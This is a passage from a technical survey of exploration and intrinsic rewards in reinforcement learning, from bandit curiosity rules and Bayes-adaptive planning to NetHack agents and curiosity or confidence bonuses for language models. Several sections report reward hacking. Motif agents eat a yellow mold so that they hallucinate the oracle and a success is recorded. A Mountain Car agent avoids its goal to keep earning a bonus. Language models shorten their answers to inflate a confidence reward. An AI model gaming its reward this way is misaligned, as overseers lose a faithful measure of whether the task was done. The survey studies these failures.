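The threshold η represents boredom and stops the agent from pursuing trivial information. Suppose η is 0.1 and the last step brought a reward of 0.4. If the agent also learned 0.6 units of information, it explores next, because 0.6 minus η is 0.5, which is more than the reward. If it learned only 0.3 units, it pursues the reward.

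Peterson and Verstynen tested the rule mostly on bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. They compared eight agents that differed only in how they explored. In one task rewards were very rare: the best of ten options gave a reward 2 percent of the time and the others 1 percent. Another had 121 options, and the best one became the worst after the agents had learned to choose it. The rule matched the other methods or did somewhat better.

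The rule had a large advantage in only one task, where the payoff of the best option fell over the first 20 trials and then recovered. The other agents did little better than chance there because early rewards led them away from the right choice. An agent that explores without regard to reward isn't misled by those early rewards. The rule was also much less sensitive to its settings when Peterson and Verstynen tried 1,000 random ones. In a simple foraging task on a grid, it reached the maximum reward sooner than an agent that added an exploration bonus to its reward.

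These results bear more directly on the claim about several drives than the Princeton experiments do. The score counts only reward, and an agent with a second, independent aim did at least as well as agents that explored for the sake of reward. However, the tasks are very small, and curiosity stops controlling the agent's behavior once there is little left to learn. Curiosity can take over again if the world changes and gives the agent something new to learn, which is desirable when rewards shift.

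The rule also has a technical weakness, because it compares reward directly with information as if they had the same units. If a designer doubled every reward, the agent in the example would have received 0.8 instead of 0.4 and stopped exploring, although doubling all rewards does not change which behaviour is best. The designer therefore has to decide how much reward counts relative to information, just as they would have to set the weight of a novelty bonus.

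Peterson and Verstynen prove that switching between seeking reward and seeking information is optimal for an objective that counts, at each step, whichever of the two is larger. They admit that using this objective is a kind of sleight of hand. It replaces the original problem, exploring exactly as much as future reward justifies, which they consider intractable, with one they can solve. Their rule is therefore a candidate for bounded agents that can't work out what a piece of information will be worth to them later. An agent that could work this out would collect at least as much reward with reward as its only aim.

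## Exploration learned from a single reward

If an agent that pursues only task reward could work out how much each piece of information would add to its later reward, it would explore exactly as much as needed to maximize that reward, and its designer would not need to add a bonus. This is the main argument against the claim that sparse or shifting rewards favour agents with several drives. The theory dates to the 1950s and is fairly clear. The experiments are newer, and in several of them the designers supplied part of the exploration in another way.

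### Planning through one's own learning

A Bayes-adaptive agent starts with a probability for each world it might be in, whereas ordinary planning treats the world as known. The agent's knowledge is part of its state, which is a pair ⟨s, h⟩, where s is the physical state and h is the history of its observations, actions and rewards. Every action changes h as well as s, so the agent can compare plans partly by what it would learn from them. A rule that picks an action for every such pair is a complete learning algorithm. The best rule has the highest expected return over the agent's lifetime, including the time it spends learning.

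In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each bite gives a reward of 21. Moving between the weed and a nearby bush subtracts 5 from its reward. In one world out of ten, each bite at the bush gives 150, and in the others it gives nothing. The caterpillar knows these odds, but it has to take a bite at the bush to find out which world it is in. The discount factor is 0.95.

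Eating the weed forever is worth 21/(1 − 0.95) = 420. The alternative is to go to the bush and try one bite:

- If the bush is good, the caterpillar stays there, which is worth 150/0.05 = 3,000.
- If it is empty, the caterpillar gets nothing for that bite, pays 5 to go back and then eats the weed. This is worth −5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420, or about 374.
- Weighted by their probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the two outcomes average 637. Including the journey, the plan is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637, or about 600.

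The best plan is therefore to explore. On average, a bite at the bush is worth only 15, less than a bite of the weed. The trip is still worthwhile because the caterpillar can turn back if the bush is empty and stay if it isn't. Its only reward is food minus a penalty for travel.

By the same reasoning, these payoffs make it worthwhile for the caterpillar to leave the weed only if the chance of a good bush is above about 2.8 percent. Even at ten percent, a caterpillar with a discount factor below about 0.82 does better to stay, because the good meals would come too late to make up for the ones it misses.

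Most practical algorithms don't plan this way. Lidayan and colleagues model them as "certainty-equivalent" learners, which choose the best fixed policy under their current beliefs and ignore that they will change it as they learn more. Such a learner values moving permanently to the bush at −5 + 0.95 × 15/0.05 = 280. Staying on the weed is worth 420, so the learner never leaves, even though it has the correct odds.

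A designer can fix this by adding a one-time bonus of 150 for the first bite at the bush. Moving there now appears to be worth −5 + 0.95 × (300 + 150) = 422.5, just more than staying. The learner goes, takes a bite, and returns if the bush is empty, exactly as the Bayes-adaptive caterpillar does. But if the designer gave the bonus for every bite, the learner would stay at the bush for life even if it were empty.

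Lidayan and colleagues interpret intrinsic rewards in general as corrections of this sort. They prove that the gap in reward between a learner and the best possible learner is a discounted sum over the learner's steps, where each step adds the difference in value between the best action and the one the learner chose. A bonus therefore helps only if it leads to better choices.

### Information and opportunity

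The value of a Bayes-adaptive state has two parts:

V*(⟨s, h⟩) = V*(⟨s, h₀⟩) + [V*(⟨s, h⟩) − V*(⟨s, h₀⟩)].

The first term is the value of opportunity, which is what the agent could expect from its physical state s with only its initial knowledge, h₀. The part in brackets is the value of information, which is how much the agent's experience has changed that expectation.

For the caterpillar on the weed, the value of opportunity is 600. If it learned that the bush was good without giving up any reward to find out, it could expect −5 + 0.95 × 3,000 = 2,845, so the value of information would be 2,245. If it learned that the bush was empty, it could expect only 420, a change of −180. The average of these two changes, weighted by their probabilities, is 62.5. It is positive because knowing in advance saves the caterpillar useless trips.

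Different bonuses correct different errors in an agent's value estimates. Novelty, prediction error and information gain stand in for the value of information, which certainty-equivalent learners underestimate. A reward for getting closer to a goal corrects estimates of opportunity that are too low because an untrained network doesn't represent places near the goal as valuable. A penalty for surprising events corrects estimates that are too high, for example when a driverless car is near an erratic driver.

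Empowerment rewards the mutual information between an agent's actions and their results, which equals H(A | s) − H(A | s, s′), where s′ is the next state. The first term favours trying varied actions, and the second penalizes situations where actions stop having distinguishable effects. Lidayan and colleagues use this penalty to explain why empowered agents in earlier work sometimes hid from predators in a tiny corner. A corner offers few options, but once a predator catches the agent, the agent's actions have no effect at all.

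Bonuses fail when they match the real value poorly. A noisy television produces prediction errors but no information that raises later reward, and controlling the display in the alarm example doesn't raise it either. Similarly, a penalty for surprise could send a driverless taxi on a long detour around Times Square because the advertisements there keep changing.

On this account, an agent with accurate values has nothing to gain from a bonus. But calculating those values exactly is infeasible in most worlds, so practical agents have to approximate them. With only two actions and two possible results of each, there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories after 20 steps.

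### Bonuses that leave the aim unchanged

A designer who adds a bonus to correct an estimate doesn't want the agent to end up pursuing the bonus. The bonus that Ng and colleagues proved safe, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), avoids this. Φ is called the potential, and the return with this bonus is

Σ γᵗ[rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)]
= Σ γᵗrₜ + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + …
= Σ γᵗrₜ − Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs, so the terms cancel. In an endless task, Φ has to stay bounded so that the discounted last term shrinks to zero. The remaining term depends only on where the agent starts, so it is the same for every policy and can't change which one is best.

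For example, let γ = 0.9 and suppose an agent starts at a potential of 1, passes through a state with a potential of 3, and finishes at 0. Its bonuses are 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 and then −3, for a total return of 1.7 + 0.9 × (−3) = −1. If it goes through a state with a potential of 5 instead, its bonuses are 3.5 and then −5, and the total is still −1. The first bonus differs between the two routes, and this early signal guides a learner whose own estimates are still poor.

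Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form changes the best policy in at least one environment.

Novelty doesn't fit the original formula because it depends on the past, while Φ depends only on the current state. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let Φ depend on the whole history. For example, Φ can be the number of different places the agent has visited. Over the agent's lifetime the terms cancel as before and leave −Φ(h₀), so the best learning algorithm remains the best, and the converse holds here too.

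Ordinary training, where the learner looks for a policy that does well over one episode, adds a complication. In an episode of N steps, the sum also leaves the term γᴺΦ, where Φ is measured at the end of the episode and so depends on what the agent did. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this problem eventually goes away if Φ has an upper limit and never falls. A count of places visited meets both conditions. Once the count almost stops rising, it can't give one policy a noticeable advantage over another.

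One experiment used 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, worth 10 points. When its bonus came from a potential equal to the number of different levers tried so far, a DQN agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus, then settled on the rewarded lever. When the bonus was instead for variety in its last ten choices, the agent kept switching between the rewarded lever and the others.

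They found a similar contrast in *Mountain Car*, where a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. When they rewarded distance from the lowest point, the car learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential prevented this but didn't speed up learning. Using the greatest distance reached so far prevented it and also sped up learning. They also converted a curiosity bonus to this form, and in a small test the agent stopped watching a noisy television and found the real reward.

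These results weaken one argument for lasting drives, because bonuses can help an agent explore without giving it a permanent reason to keep exploring. However, the proofs describe the best policies, and practical training can break their assumptions. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee requires a fixed potential, while in modern systems the estimates of value and novelty change during training. For example, if an agent learns from stored experience, some of the stored bonuses may come from an outdated potential, in which case the terms no longer cancel.

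### Learning to explore from task reward

Meta-reinforcement learning can approximate Bayes-adaptive planning without listing every history, because training across many tasks reinforces any exploration that raises the agent's total reward.

Lidayan and colleagues ran a small version with a two-armed bandit. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent had ten pulls per game. Without any bonus, the agent tried both arms too often early in training and gradually learned to explore less. Exploring less was correct because a single win identifies the better arm with 90 percent confidence.

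A potential equal to the number of pulls of the first arm that gave a reward *discouraged* exploration and sped up training. When the researchers instead rewarded the agent directly for those pulls, it learned to stay with that arm even if the first win had been luck. Exploring less was what helped here, so a general drive to explore would have made matters worse.

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), Rentschler and Roberts asked what an agent needs in order to learn exploration from task reward. They trained Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to predict the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. In tests, the agent chose actions according to these values, with no bonus for exploring.

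One task was a bandit with three arms, each with an unknown chance of giving a reward. After every episode, the arms had a 1/n chance of being replaced by new ones, so each set lasted n episodes on average. The other was *Frozen Lake*, in which the agent crosses a small grid with holes in it and receives a reward of 1/t for reaching the goal in t steps. The grid changed in the same way. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than random play, and 1 means it did as well as an agent that knows the answer from the start.

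Rentschler and Roberts also tested ε-greedy exploration and Thompson sampling on the bandit. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff for each arm from a probability distribution updated with past results, then picks the arm with the highest draw.

| Average episodes per task | ε-greedy, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Transformer, bandit | Transformer, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
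| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

The transformer's advantage disappeared when tasks didn't repeat, because it had no later episode in which to use what it had learned. Memory was just as important. In the bandit, the transformer scored 0.547 with a memory of 64 tokens (the units in which it reads its record) and −0.052 with 32. Episodes in the grid are longer, so it needed more memory there, and its score fell from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256.

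The agent's lead over Thompson sampling is larger than the margin of error. But Thompson sampling is designed for good results in the long run, so the agent had an advantage from training on tasks of this length.

It is less clear that the transformer explored because information would lead to more reward later. In one version, Rentschler and Roberts set the discount factor between episodes to zero, so rewards after the current episode no longer counted. The transformer still explored the bandit about as well as before. They suggest that the network's value estimates vary with details of its context, much like random draws from a distribution over possible values, and call this "pseudo-Thompson sampling". If so, part of the exploration was a fortunate side effect of that variation. The grid gives better evidence for the theory, because counting later episodes raised the score there from 0.408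 to 0.670.

Rentschler and Roberts also supplied some of the exploration. They generated all the training data with uniformly random actions, so the agent never had to discover the rewards it learned from. Before each test, they filled its context with more random play. The near-zero scores on tasks that didn't repeat suggest that this play revealed little about the current task, but it may have caused the variation in the agent's choices. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn from task reward how to use exploration, but much weaker evidence that the agent could have found a reward that random play almost never reaches.

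Even in the small grid, the agent closed only 55.2 percent of the gap between random and perfect play, according to a second, lower figure from Rentschler and Roberts. In ten trials on one grid, it still spent 73 percent of its steps in the later episodes on the starting square and the square below. In some trials it never reached the goal, and in others it found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring. The worst failures came from walking into walls.

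### Scoring the best of several tries

An agent can also learn to explore from task reward if the training objective adds up that reward differently. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, begin with the point that an agent with only one try should take the action it currently thinks is best. Their objective, called ReMax, scores a policy by the best of M tries:

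J(π) = 𝔼[max(μ(A₁), …, μ(A_M))].

The actions A₁ to A_M are independent draws from the policy π, and μ(A) is the value of action A. The average also covers the agent's uncertainty about these values.

In their simplest example, one of two arms pays 1 and the other pays nothing, and the agent is 75 percent sure that the right-hand arm is the one that pays. If it chooses that arm with probability p, then

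J(p) = 0.75[1 − (1 − p)ᴹ] + 0.25[1 − pᴹ].

| Tries | Best probability of choosing the right-hand arm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

With two or more tries, the best policy is to vary the choice, even though the formula contains no reward for novelty or randomness. Once the agent knows which arm gives the reward, it no longer has an incentive to explore, and the best policy is to choose that arm every time.

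But the random policy doesn't use the result of one try to choose the next. An agent with memory could try the right-hand arm first and switch if it failed, which would guarantee a success within two tries and a score of 1, compared with 0.81 for the random policy. Like the recency bonus in the worm world, randomness here is a crude substitute for remembering what the agent has already tried.

ReMax also makes the agent slower to commit to one arm. If the agent knows the values and one arm is better, the objective becomes 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, where m can now be a fraction. Its slope is m(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹. At p = 0.9, the slope is 1 when m = 1 but only 0.2 when m = 2, so the agent has less incentive to give up the worse arm and keeps trying it longer.

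Nishimori and colleagues built the objective into the PPO algorithm and called the result RePPO. It uses the agent's value estimates instead of real retries, because going back to the same situation is usually impossible. Their largest test was *Craftax*, an expanded version of Crafter, with a billion steps of training:

| Agent | Added bonus | Percentage of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 9.31 |
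| PPO | RND | 9.62 |
| PPO | Random action | 11.66 |
| PPO | RND and random action | 11.68 |
| PPO with a value for each action | Random action | 11.85 |
| RePPO, m = 1.2 | None | 11.87 |
| RePPO, m = 1.4 | None | 10.79 |

RePPO matched the best agent with a bonus but did not meaningfully beat it. It replaced a bonus for random action with another way of keeping the agent's actions random, so the result is weak evidence about curiosity. The designer still has to choose how much the agent should explore, since raising m from 1.2 to 1.4 lowered performance by about half the original gain.

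In *MinAtar*, a set of four simplified Atari games, RePPO did best of all the PPO-based agents, including those with bonuses. But on ten full Atari games with frequent rewards, the agents that explored least did best. Nishimori and colleagues think the exploration in their larger experiments was mostly random variation in actions rather than a coordinated search for information. So these tests don't show whether ReMax could solve a game such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent makes almost no progress through random variation.

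### One goal and no reward

Random actions are equally useless in the tasks in *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024). A simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block into a bin or insert a peg into a hole, and another agent had to find its way through a spiral maze. The agents received no reward, not even for success. Each got only one observation of the goal, such as the block in the correct bin.

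The method is contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Each matching pair combines a state and the action taken in it with a state that came later in the same episode. One part of the network turns state s and action a into a list of numbers φ(s, a), and another turns a possible future state x into a list ψ(x). Training makes the product φ(s, a)·ψ(x) large for real pairs and small for shuffled ones. To reach a goal g, the agent favours actions for which φ(s, a)·ψ(g) is large. While collecting data, it always tries to reach the final goal, with no easier goals along the way.

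| Task | Successes of random play | Average trials before the agent's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | 0 in 600,000 trials | 3,197 |
| Block in bin | 0 in 600,000 trials | 9,329 |
| Peg in hole | 0 in 600,000 trials | 15,895 |
| Spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 trials | 11,724 |

The agents did considerably better than ones that practised on a range of easier goals chosen by people. They also beat SAC, even when SAC received a detailed reward for progress. The robot learned to move its hand, then push the object, then pick it up, before it had ever succeeded. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as flipping the lid over or pushing the block far away. Liu and colleagues counted the different positions each object had been in, and this number levelled off once the agent was succeeding reliably.

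An observer might attribute this early behaviour to curiosity or play, but the agent had only one goal. This is the most impressive experiment in favour of a single objective, because nobody gave the agent examples of the task being solved.

The method isn't quite as simple as its title suggests, because the agent collects data for only one goal but its policy also trains on many other goals taken from its experience. Results got worse when Liu and colleagues trained the policy on the final goal alone. This resembles Scheduled Auxiliary Control, where side tasks helped the robot learn to stack, except that here the agent never pursues the side goals while collecting data. The objective also includes a bonus for random action. Exploration was ineffective when a single network that took in the state, action and goal together replaced the comparison of two separate lists of numbers.

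Liu and colleagues could not explain why the method explored so well. A follow-up by Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, gives a likely explanation. If training makes φ(s, a) match the average ψ of the states that follow, then maximizing φ(s, a)·ψ(g) amounts to maximizing a discounted sum of ψ(sₜ)·ψ(g). The agent then acts as if it earned a reward at every step for being in a state that resembles the goal.

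That resemblance changes with experience:

1. An untrained network represents all states in much the same way, so almost everything resembles the goal.
2. As the agent explores, the network has to learn to tell visited states apart. Whatever they all share with the goal is no help with this, so training removes it. Places where the agent has been without finding the goal stop resembling it.
3. The agent moves on to places that still do.
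4. When it reaches the goal, the states along the successful route come to resemble the goal, and the agent follows that route again.

Bastankhah and colleagues proved a version of the second step under simplifying assumptions. They also reproduced the behaviour in a four-room maze and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, using tables of numbers instead of neural networks. The exploration therefore comes from the learning rule rather than from large networks.

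This complicates the idea that the agent explores without an intrinsic reward, because it has an implicit one that comes from its own experience and fades in familiar places, much as a novelty bonus does. But no designer added this reward as a second aim, and it always depends on the goal. It is more like a changing guess about where the goal might be than a preference for new places. In another test, Liu and colleagues gave an agent in a maze a goal that was impossible to reach. The agent seemed to head for the goal and then got stuck, leaving a fair part of the maze unexplored. An agent that sought novelty for its own sake would have had a reason to explore elsewhere.

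### Where one reward is enough

A single reward can produce good exploration when the agent remembers what it learns, will be able to use it, and gives enough weight to later reward. The agent also needs a way to recognize which information is worth having. A Bayes-adaptive agent calculates the value of information, and a meta-trained agent learns it from earlier tasks. A limited planner may do neither, and limited planners were the ones that benefited from an internal reward in Sorg and colleagues' planning-depth experiment.

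Meta-training has its own sparse-reward problem. An agent can't learn from task reward that exploring is useful unless it sometimes explores far enough to get that reward. If every training task were like a large Deep Sea grid, even an agent with an excellent memory would get almost no signal about how to explore. Designers can avoid this by including easier tasks or, as in single-goal learning, by showing the agent what success looks like. Neither kind of help is available in a game where the score has always been zero and the agent has no picture of the goal, but a novelty bonus still gives the agent something to learn from.

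The agent's starting beliefs matter too. Suppose the caterpillar thinks the chance of a good bush is one percent when it is really ten. It stays on the weed, loses 180 on average, and never discovers its mistake because it never visits the bush. A built-in urge to try the bush would solve the problem. But if the chance really were one percent, the same urge would make the caterpillar lose about 44 on average.

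An outer search over many caterpillars could therefore favour the urge where good bushes are common. It could do just as well by favouring caterpillars that care only about food but start life with accurate beliefs about how common good bushes are. Lidayan and colleagues argue that rewards are more practical than beliefs because it can be difficult to build prior knowledge into a neural network before it learns, and much easier to add a reward that points it in the right direction.

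## Curiosity bonuses and language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning most heavily on language models. These models first learn from enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, so they begin reinforcement learning with much of the knowledge that a curious agent in an Atari game has to discover for itself. Researchers first used this knowledge to reward other agents, and later asked whether language models learn better with a bonus added to their reward.

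### Motif

In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects objects. The dungeon is different in every game, and winning takes tens of thousands of steps. Ordinary novelty bonuses help little, because an agent can keep finding new things without making progress in the game.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, replaced novelty with a language model's judgement of what is worth finding:

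1. They trained agents on the game score and collected the short messages that NetHack displays during play, such as "You find a hidden door."
2. They gave Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, 500,000 pairs of messages. For each pair it picked the more promising message or neither.
3. They trained a small network to give each message a number r, so that the model prefers message 1 to message 2 with probability e^r₁/(e^r₁ + e^r₂). If the numbers are 2 and 0, for example, the probability is 88 percent.
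4. A new agent then played the game with these numbers as its reward. Messages in the bottom half earned nothing, and the reward for the rest was r/N³, where N counts how often the message has appeared in the current game. A second appearance therefore earns an eighth as much as the first.

Agents trained on this reward alone reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. Agents trained on both rewards did best. Two harder tasks gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on that reward, alone or with an RND bonus, never succeeded, while Motif's agents made progress even without the task reward. In the easier task of reaching the second level, agents with the RND bonus ended up ahead.

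The first result is weaker evidence than it sounds for pursuing something other than the objective, because the researchers' prompt told Llama 2 to prefer play that raises the score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". A prompt without these hints also worked, though less well. The model also preferred messages about opening doors. Opening a door earns few points but usually leads to places where the agent can score, which is why Klissarov and colleagues compare the reward to a value function. The reward is mostly a more informative version of the task reward, like the bonuses that researchers learned by gradient for Atari games.

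The combined reward is better evidence for a mixture. Agents trained only on the score rushed down into the dungeon before they were strong enough to survive. Agents trained only on Motif's reward lived longer and killed more monsters, and agents trained on both used those fighting skills to go deeper. When the researchers raised the weight on the score, results fell towards those of the score-only agents.

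Llama 2 supplied the rankings, but people chose everything else, including the prompt, the weights and the division by N³. The division was critical because without it, agents got stuck in loops, trying to use weapons and armour when their available actions didn't allow it.

### An agent that hallucinated its goal

In the hardest task, the agent earned a reward for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With both rewards, Motif's agents succeeded about 30 percent of the time, but they almost never left the first level. They survived for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, then killed and ate it, which made them hallucinate, so monsters looked like other characters. If an agent avoided attacking a nearby monster for long enough, the monster might look like the oracle, and the software would record a success.

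Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because agents trained on either reward alone did not do it. But the loophole was in the task reward, which depended only on what the agent saw. The agents learned the skills to exploit it from Motif's reward. A developer who selected agents by their recorded success would have kept these agents.

The behaviour also depended on the prompt's exact wording. When the researchers reworded it without changing its meaning, the agents went down the dungeon and found the real oracle. With the original prompt and a rule that hallucinated oracles didn't count, some agents still succeeded, but less often.

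In another case, Motif's reward made behaviour more sensible by adding a human preference that the score lacked. The player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points. Agents trained on the score killed it in 99.4 percent of games, compared with 33.4 percent for agents trained on Motif's reward, although the second figure varied widely between runs.

### Motif without the collected games

Motif needs a varied set of messages before training starts, and these came from agents trained on the score. For tasks with sparse rewards, this amounts to borrowing a dense reward from another task. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) removed this step in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. Their system, ONI, sends messages from the agent's own play to a language model, which labels each one as helpful or unhelpful. A reward network learns from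 these labels while the agent trains.

The best version matched Motif on every task except the oracle task. It used labels for about 810,000 messages in two billion steps of play, and did about as well with 1 percent of those labels. Agents given only the task reward failed completely on the sparse-reward tasks. The researchers could also change the agents' behavior by changing the prompt, for example from collecting gold without killing to killing without collecting gold.

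Zheng and colleagues explain that novelty bonuses work poorly in NetHack because the agent has to rediscover facts about the game that a language model already has from its training text. For example, a novelty bonus treats a key and a pebble alike until the agent has learned what keys do. MaestroMotif, a later system from some of the same researchers, uses a language model's feedback to design separate skills.

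### Reasoning models start with some right answers

A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. In the usual training method, it earns a reward only if the final answer is correct. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes this reward as sparse, because nothing scores the steps in between, and notes that exploration comes mainly from randomness in the model's choice of words.

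GRPO, a standard algorithm, has the model generate a group of answers to each question. Each answer's learning signal is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the correct ones get a signal of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

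An untrained network would be in that position on almost every question, but a pretrained model is not. For example, Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, solves 1.5 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, on one try and 8.4 percent when given 16 tries at each. After GRPO training with no bonus, it solves about 21 percent on one try and 42 percent with 16. On many questions, a pretrained model can therefore find the first reward by chance from the start of training, which no agent could do in a large Deep Sea grid.

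The more common problem is that the model narrows its answers too early. Suppose it solves one problem half the time and another 1 percent of the time. With 512 tries at each, it would almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first probability to 100 percent and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy on one try rises from 25.5 to 50 percent, but accuracy with 512 tries falls from nearly 100 to 50 percent. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports this pattern in real models, which, given hundreds of tries, do worse after training than before.

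A bonus in this setting therefore has to preserve possible answers more than discover new ones. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) added a bonus for answers with unusual internal representations in the model. With this bonus, the trained model no longer did worse than the original when given many tries. A developer who takes the best of many answers selects directly for such variety, much as ReMax does, but one who counts only the first answer has little reason to keep it.

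### A curiosity bonus that works best when it stops

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with and without a curiosity bonus. They first tried counting how often the model had given similar answers, as pseudo-counts do for Atari screens. This failed because nearly all the answers fell into a few neighbouring groups, so the counts could hardly distinguish one line of reasoning from another.

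They then rewarded answers that the model itself found improbable. For an answer with T tokens (words or parts of words), the bonus is

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁, q),

where q is the question and π is the probability the model gave to each token oₜ. They capped the bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward. If the fraction is a quarter, a correct answer worth 1 can earn at most 1.25, and a wrong answer worth −1 can improve only to −0.75. An unusual wrong answer therefore never beats a correct one, and a confident wrong answer gets the heaviest penalty.

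The researchers chose the bonus and the cap, and compared several schedules for its weight:

| Bonus during training | Average accuracy on four tests, one try | AIME 2024, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 41.9% |
| Constant | 48.2% | 39.0% |
| Falls in a straight line | 48.7% | 40.4% |
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.7% | 44.9% |
| Strong at first, then switched off | 50.6% | 48.5% |

A permanent bonus gave no average gain on one try and did slightly worse with 16 tries. The best schedule removed the bonus partway through, and the model kept its advantage to the end of the run. Comparing the schedules was in effect a small outer search over reward functions, and temporary curiosity did best. The gain is modest, however. The AIME has 30 problems, so 6.6 points is about two of them. The score of 50.6 is also the best of four schedules, compared on the same tests that the researchers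 used to report their gain.

Dai and colleagues also tested a bonus for PPO, which trains a value network alongside the model. They gave that network several outputs, trained each on different samples of the data, and rewarded the model where the outputs disagreed. With 16 outputs, average accuracy rose from 46.5 to 48.6 percent, while two outputs made almost no difference. The outputs disagreed less as training went on, so the bonus partly faded by itself.

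### Rewarding randomness

A simpler way to keep answers varied is to reward the entropy of the model's next token, as SAC does for a robot's actions. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) finds that the usual version of this bonus helps language models little. It attributes this to the huge number of possible responses, very few of which are correct, so rewarding randomness mostly makes useless responses more likely. The paper's alternative measures entropy over a smaller set of tokens and adjusts the bonus's weight automatically.

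*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) had more success with a bonus that adjusts itself to keep entropy, or randomness, near a target. The designers set the target at the pretrained model's level, so the bonus prevents a loss of variety without rewarding the model for ever more of it. Without the bonus, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose quickly and then levelled off, while with it accuracy kept rising and ended higher.

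### Rewarding confidence

Other researchers obtained gains by rewarding confidence instead. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced INTUITOR, which rewards a model only for self-certainty, a measure of how strongly it favours some next tokens over others. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded low entropy, without information about which answers were correct, and reported better reasoning.

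It is odd that rewarding uncertainty and rewarding certainty can both help. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the second effect with a related reward, given for agreeing with the most common of the model's own answers. Let p be the probability of that answer, and let β set the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimized this reward, the new probability would be

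p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40 percent probability rises to 64, 83 and then 93 percent in three rounds. Real training moves in the same direction, but more slowly. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. The reward helps when the model's most probable answers are usually right, because it makes the model give them more consistently.

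He and colleagues checked this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model just became surer of its original answer, right or wrong. On a larger set of problems, rewarding majority answers at first worked as well as or better than rewarding correct ones, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps. Small training sets were safer, and even training on problems the model got wrong sometimes improved its answers to others.

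The same thing happens with computer code. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems. They compared four confidence rewards with a reward for passing tests. These are the results for the best two on new problems after 80 steps:

| Reward | One try | Four tries | Eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
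| Passing tests | 17.9% | 27.3% | 30.8% |
| Probability of the tokens chosen | 14.7% | 23.0% | 26.9% |
| Low entropy | 14.0% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

The confidence rewards had done better early on. With a shorter limit on answer length, models trained with the low-entropy reward scored 16.6 percent at step 30, while those trained with the reward for passing tests scored 15.4 percent at step 100. But the models trained with confidence rewards then learned to raise their confidence by giving shorter answers. Their average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to 1,000 or fewer, and they stopped working through hard problems.

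Jin and colleagues also tried confidence as a warm-up before ordinary training. After 50 steps of self-certainty and 40 of GRPO, accuracy was 15.1 percent, about the same as the 15.4 percent from GRPO alone. After 105 steps of self-certainty, it was 12.0 percent. The warm-up could save some of the work of writing tests, but it didn't produce a better model.

### Two imperfect rewards

These confidence rewards replaced the task reward, so they test one substitute at a time. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, tested whether two substitutes are better. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics without correct answers, using self-certainty, agreement among the model's own final answers, or both with equal weight. They measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with one try each:

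- With self-certainty alone, responses shrank to about 100 tokens, and accuracy was down to 22.4 percent by step 160 and eventually reached zero.
- With agreement alone, accuracy reached 75.0 percent at step 60, then fell from 71.8 percent to zero between steps 120 and 140. The model wrote long responses that mostly ended in the same answer.
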